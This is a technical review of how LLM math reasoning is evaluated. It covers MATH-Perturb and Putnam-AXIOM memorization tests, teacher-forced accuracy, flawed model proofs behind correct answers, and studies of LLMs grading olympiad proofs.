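*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also tests models on altered problems, and it includes a control for memorization. It starts from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a high-school competition benchmark. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem with as few edits as possible. Both versions have a different answer from the original, but the original method still works on the "simple" version and fails on the "hard" one. A second annotator checked each answer, and the team reviewed every problem where the answer from OpenAI's o1-mini differed from the answer key.

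Of the 279 originals, 164 come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. The drop on simple changes should be larger for the training problems if memorization causes it, but similar for both sets if the altered problems are just harder. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the simple changes.

| Model | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 88.4 → 87.8 | 87.0 → 87.8 |
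| GPT-4o | 68.9 → 61.0 | 64.3 → 63.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8 → 57.3 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1 → 35.4 | 24.3 → 26.1 |
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 → 7.3 | 5.2 → 7.8 |

MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, is an example of heavy memorization. It solved 53 of the 164 training problems in their original form but only 12 after the changes, while its score on the test problems rose from 6 to 9 out of 115. Llama shows a milder version of this pattern. After the changes, GPT-4o solved 13 fewer training problems and one fewer test problem, which also fits memorization, though the numbers are small. Claude's score fell on both groups, so its drop needs another explanation, unless it had also trained on the test problems, which are public.

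o1-preview scored 87.8% on both the original high-school problems and the versions with simple changes. These problems are much easier for it than Putnam problems, so the result does not rule out memorization on the Putnam. But it does show that unfamiliar numbers do not automatically lower the model's score, which makes its 8-point drop on Putnam-AXIOM harder to attribute to a general weakness with changed questions. Harder arithmetic or faulty answers could still explain the drop.

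Putnam-AXIOM has no equivalent of the test problems. All of its original problems come from the same public archive, so a drop caused by memorization looks the same in its results as a drop caused by harder variants.

Every model did much worse on the hard changes. Scores fell to 72.4% for o1-preview, 39.4% for GPT-4o and 38.7% for Claude. Much of this drop is expected, because the annotators deliberately made these problems harder. The mistakes are more informative than the scores. In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten around a table, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the altered version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. This lowers the probability to 1/36, because the person in the middle seat speaks second in only two of the six possible orders.

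Claude reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12. When the researchers repeated the question 20 times, Claude was right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 error cases by hand and estimated that memorization caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's. They attributed an error to memorization when a model assumed the original conditions or applied the original method without checking that it still worked. Some models gave the original answer, although it appeared nowhere in the question.

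Putnam-AXIOM can't detect reliance on memorized methods, because the original method still works on the altered problems. The drop in accuracy may also overstate how much models recall answers, if the altered problems are harder than the originals.

### Exams that the models could not have seen

A new Putnam exam doesn't need variants, at least until its solutions are online. AxiomProver, the system that solved the whole December 2025 exam, has no connection with this benchmark despite its name. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, Axiom Math's collection of the proofs, shows that the system finished the last four proofs in the days after the competition. Problem A1 took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens, and its proof is 652 lines of Lean. A3 took 165 minutes, and its proof is 1,333 lines. The next exam is on 5 December 2026, so there are no comparable results for it yet.

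AxiomProver could not have recalled solutions to these problems, so AI can now solve Putnam problems without relying on memory, whatever share of the 2024 scores came from it. Current systems also solve problems well beyond competition level. OpenAI has released 722 research papers with AI-created solutions to problems across mathematics, according to The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math*.

This is weak evidence of what o1-preview or GPT-4o did in 2024. AxiomProver is a later system in which several AI agents work together on formal proofs, whereas the models in Putnam-AXIOM wrote a single answer in ordinary mathematical language. A model that can solve new problems may also recall the answers to old ones, which would make its score on the old problems too high.

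There is some weak evidence from the period itself. In *Putnam 2024*, a discussion on a forum for Lean users, Rute (2024) passed on a report that OpenAI's o1 had done very well on the exam held the day before. He warned that nothing was official. There was no grading rubric, and the person who made the claim had not posted the model's answers.

A direct test would be to give the 2024 models the exams of December 2024 and 2025 and compare their scores with those on older exams of similar difficulty. But the two new exams have too few problems. For a model that solves about half the problems, the score has a standard error of 14 points on one twelve-problem exam and 10 points on two. Distinguishing a gap the size of o1-preview's from chance would take many more exams.

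## What the written solutions show beyond the final answer

Putnam-AXIOM marks only the boxed answer, so a lucky guess or a faulty argument can earn full marks, though a Putnam grader would give such a solution very little credit. In the forum discussion that Rute started about the December 2024 exam, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at the solution by OpenAI's o1-pro to a problem asking for all primes from 7 upwards with a certain property. The model found that 7 works and gave it as the only answer, on the grounds that larger primes seemed unlikely to have such an odd property. Buzzard guessed that this was worth at most 1 point out of 10.

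### Correct answers from faulty arguments

In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati and colleagues looked at solutions by several models. Those by o1-preview mostly followed the same path as the reference solution but often relied on claims the model had not proved. GPT-4o's solutions had the same weakness and also contained leaps in logic.

One example is o1-preview's solution to problem A6 of 2022. The problem concerns 2n numbers x₁ < x₂ < … < x₂ₙ between −1 and 1. The gaps x₂ − x₁, x₄ − x₃ and so on must add up to 1, and must still do so when every number is cubed, raised to the fifth power, and so on through the first m odd powers. The task is to find the largest possible m, and the answer is n.

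The model argued that m equations in 2n variables can have a solution only if m is at most 2n. It added that the variables have fewer than 2n "effective degrees of freedom", because they must be in order and lie between −1 and 1, and concluded that m = n. This argument doesn't rule out values of m between n and 2n. The order and bounds don't reduce the degrees of freedom either, since a condition such as x₁ < x₂ restricts the variables' values but doesn't eliminate a variable, as an equation can.

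When n = 1, counting variables would allow m = 2, which requires x₂ − x₁ = 1 and x₂³ − x₁³ = 1. Substituting x₂ = x₁ + 1 into the second equation gives 3x₁(x₁ + 1) = 0, so x₁ is 0 or −1. The problem excludes −1, and it also excludes 1, which is the value of x₂ when x₁ = 0. So m can only be 1, and a proof needs an argument of this kind for every n.

GPT-4o's solution to problem A3 of 1989 is worse. The problem is to find |z|, the distance of the complex number z from 0, given that 11z¹⁰ + 10iz⁹ + 10iz − 11 = 0. GPT-4o assumed that |z| = 1, substituted this into the equation and got trigonometric equations that it called difficult to solve. It tried several angles, found none that worked, and concluded that |z| = 1. The answer is correct, but the argument is circular, and the failed search was, if anything, a reason to doubt the assumption.

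A valid proof is short. The equation can be written as z⁹(11z + 10i) = 11 − 10iz, and a direct calculation gives

|11 − 10iz|² − |11z + 10i|² = 21(1 − |z|²).

If |z| were greater than 1, the left side of the rewritten equation would be larger in absolute value than 11z + 10i, and the right side would be smaller. If |z| were less than 1, the reverse would be true. The two sides are equal, so neither case is possible and |z| must be 1.

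The small open models also made more basic mistakes. On the 1985 problem about a polynomial with five integer roots, NuminaMath used the roots 1 to 5 and wrote that the polynomial had two nonzero coefficients, when it has six. It then gave 15 as its final answer, although its numbers add up to 17. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL left out a rounding step in a formula for a growing sequence of positive integers and gave the negative number 2 − √5 as a term.

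Gulati and colleagues give examples like these but no counts, so it isn't clear how many of o1-preview's 219 correct answers were supported by sound arguments. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured this for later models on 112 final-answer problems from recent competitions. For each solution with a correct final answer, human judges marked whether the proof was also correct. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer accuracy, but requiring a correct proof lowered Gemini's score by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

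A solution can get a low proof score even when its idea is right. For *Putnam-like dataset summary*, Bieganowski, Skiba and colleagues (2025) graded 576 solutions by six models to 96 new Putnam-style problems. On one problem, which asks for the limit of an integral, all six models found the correct value, e, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high lost many of its points for calling one part of the integral "negligible" without proof. That part is at most 1/(n + 1) even before division by n!, so one more line would have justified the claim. The prompt in this study had not asked for rigorous solutions, whereas the Putnam-AXIOM prompt asks for a detailed one.

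### Questions with two possible answers

Some Putnam-AXIOM questions have only two possible answers, such as whether a series converges or which player wins a game. A model that guesses will get about half of them right. Gulati and colleagues compared scores with and without these questions, and almost every model did better with them included. The difference was small for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers attributed this to these models doing about as well on the other questions.

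The reported counts are 26 questions with two possible answers among the 262 originals and 8 among the 60 problems with variants. The totals of 262 and 60 match neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version, so they may come from a draft between the two.

A model that guessed on all 26 questions with two possible answers and failed everything else would get 13 right on average, or 5% of the 262 problems. Eight of the 14 small open models scored below 5% on the 522 problems. If a similar share of those problems have two possible answers, guesses could account for much of what these eight models got right. Guessing also tends to hide a drop in accuracy between originals and variants, because a guess is equally likely to be right on either.

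### Teacher-forced accuracy

To get beyond the boxed answer, Gulati and colleagues propose teacher-forced accuracy (TFA). It uses the reference solution, split into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. The model sees the problem and the start of the solution and predicts the next token. Whatever it predicts, it then sees the correct token and predicts the one after that. TFA is the share of tokens it gets right:

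TFA = (1/N) Σ 1[ŝᵢ = sᵢ]

Here N is the number of tokens in the solution, sᵢ is the i-th token and ŝᵢ is the model's prediction for it. The bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 if they differ, and the sum runs from i = 1 to N.

Suppose the reference solution to the permutation problem contains the line "Hence n = 1 or n ≡ 2 mod 4", and each word, number or symbol is one token. A model might make these predictions:

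| Reference | Hence | n | = | 1 | or | n | ≡ | 2 | mod | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Thus | n | = | 1 | or | n | ≡ | 2 | mod | 8 |
| Match | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Eight of the ten predictions match, so the TFA is 0.8. The two mismatches lower the score by 0.1 each, even though swapping "Thus" and "Hence" is harmless and writing 8 in place of 4 makes the mathematics wrong.

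TFA takes little compute for an open model. A single run of the network (a forward pass) over the problem and the whole reference solution predicts each token from only the tokens before it. Companies that sell access to proprietary models usually let users request a continuation, but not the model's predictions for each token of a text they supply. Gulati and colleagues would have needed a separate request for every token, each resending all the earlier text. For a 1,000-token solution, that means 1,000 requests and about half a million tokens of repeated solution text. They therefore have no TFA scores for o1-preview, GPT-4o, GPT-4 or Claude.

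Putnam-AXIOM compares TFA with several other measures. Cross-entropy also uses the reference solution, but it depends on how much probability the model gave each correct token, so a near miss raises it less than a confident mistake does. Bits per character divides the total cross-entropy by the number of characters instead of tokens, which makes it easier to compare models that split text differently. TFA is also an average over tokens, but it lacks this correction.

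ROSCOE is a set of 18 measures that score the model's own written solution. Some compare the solution's meaning with other text, while others check for bad grammar or contradictions between steps.

### How closely TFA follows accuracy

Gulati and colleagues tested these measures on MATH, the high-school benchmark, because most models do too poorly on Putnam problems for the results to distinguish them. For 15 open models, they calculated how strongly each measure correlated with boxed accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. TFA had the highest average correlation, 0.66, followed by bits per character at 0.54 and the best ROSCOE measure at 0.53.

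Putnam-AXIOM gives the correlation of 0.66 a margin of only 0.02 and calls TFA's lead statistically significant. That margin reflects the variation between the seven subjects in MATH, with the same 15 models each time, and does not allow for the choice of models. For a single subject, a correlation of 0.66 across 15 models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9, so a different measure might well come first with another set of models.

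On Putnam-AXIOM itself, the reported correlation is 0.52, or 0.62 without two outliers, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. The published scores for the 14 open models give a correlation of 0.49, or about 0.5 without those two. Much of this correlation comes from one very weak model, Gemma-2B-Instruct, which is last on both measures. Without it, the correlation is only 0.24.

| Model | TFA | Boxed accuracy |
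|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-Base | 0.784 | 4.60% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 0.702 | 4.60% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base | 0.779 | 4.02% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.750 | 6.89% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 0.740 | 8.62% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.758 | 11.49% |

Gemma-7B-Base has the highest TFA of all 14 models, but Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct solves two and a half times as many problems. The two Gemma models solve equally many problems but have very different TFA scores. In the DeepSeek-Math family, TFA falls as accuracy rises. A likely reason for these mismatches is that developers train base models only to continue text, which is what TFA measures, and further training changes how a model writes. Gulati and colleagues suggest something similar for their two outliers, both of which were trained with reinforcement learning.

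### Whether TFA evaluates proofs

*Putnam-AXIOM* says in its abstract that TFA "automates natural language proof evaluations". The evidence does not support this, mainly because TFA never uses the model's own proof. Replacing o1-preview's flawed solution to the 2022 problem with a perfect one would not change the model's TFA.

TFA also penalises a model that would solve the problem in another way, because Putnam problems often have several good solutions and the benchmark keeps only the first one listed. Many of these solutions come from public archives, so a model that has memorized the text can get a high TFA without understanding it. Contamination could therefore raise TFA as it raises boxed accuracy.

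Another problem with the validation is that it compares TFA with boxed accuracy, the measure TFA is supposed to improve on. A perfect correlation would mean that TFA ranked models just as the boxed answers already do. A weaker one could mean that TFA detects bad reasoning behind correct answers, or that it is a poor measure. Only a comparison with human grades could show which explanation is right. In the December 2024 forum discussion, Brando Miranda, one of the benchmark's authors, wrote that the team planned to make a rubric and have people grade solutions. The 2025 paper still lists a comparison with expert grading as future work.

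Gulati and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They write that TFA may underrate models that use a different but valid approach and models trained to use tools or write code. They also warn against training a model to raise its score on such a measure, because the measure might then stop tracking ability.

### Grading the proofs themselves

In more recent work, people or language models grade the proof a model wrote. The grader often has a reference solution and a marking scheme, but the proof doesn't have to match the reference word for word.

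*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena evaluation platform from ETH Zurich and INSAIT, includes results from the December 2025 Putnam exam. The organisers accepted six sets of AI solutions written in ordinary mathematical language, and the official graders marked them with the same rubrics they used for students. The graders knew the solutions came from AI but not which system had written each set. The best set scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three contestants. It came from the open model DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, working with a program for checking and improving its proofs.

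Official graders are rarely available, so the MathArena researchers also tested language models as judges. They used the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof contest for high-school students. Three models graded the solutions, and people then reviewed all of them. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Solutions by | After human review | Three judges combined | GPT-5.4 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge |
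|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 66.1 | 58.9 |

GPT-5.4 and the combined judges gave scores very close to the final human scores, while Gemini and Claude scored the weaker solutions too high. The agreement may be closer than it would be in a blind test, because the human reviewers assessed the solutions after the models had graded them.

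*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results on a harder test. The researchers inserted subtle errors into correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO, each meant to lower the score by a certain number of points. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is the level expected by chance, and large disagreements count much more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76. The models compared stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them.

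The test suggests that a judge can do well on the mistakes that models usually make and still miss errors designed to be hard to spot. It does not contradict the MathArena result, because it had only 48 solutions and its main comparison of grading methods did not use GPT-5.4 as a judge. Deciding only whether a proof is correct seems easier than giving it points. On that task, Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 proofs, while two human judges agreed with each other 90.4% of the time.
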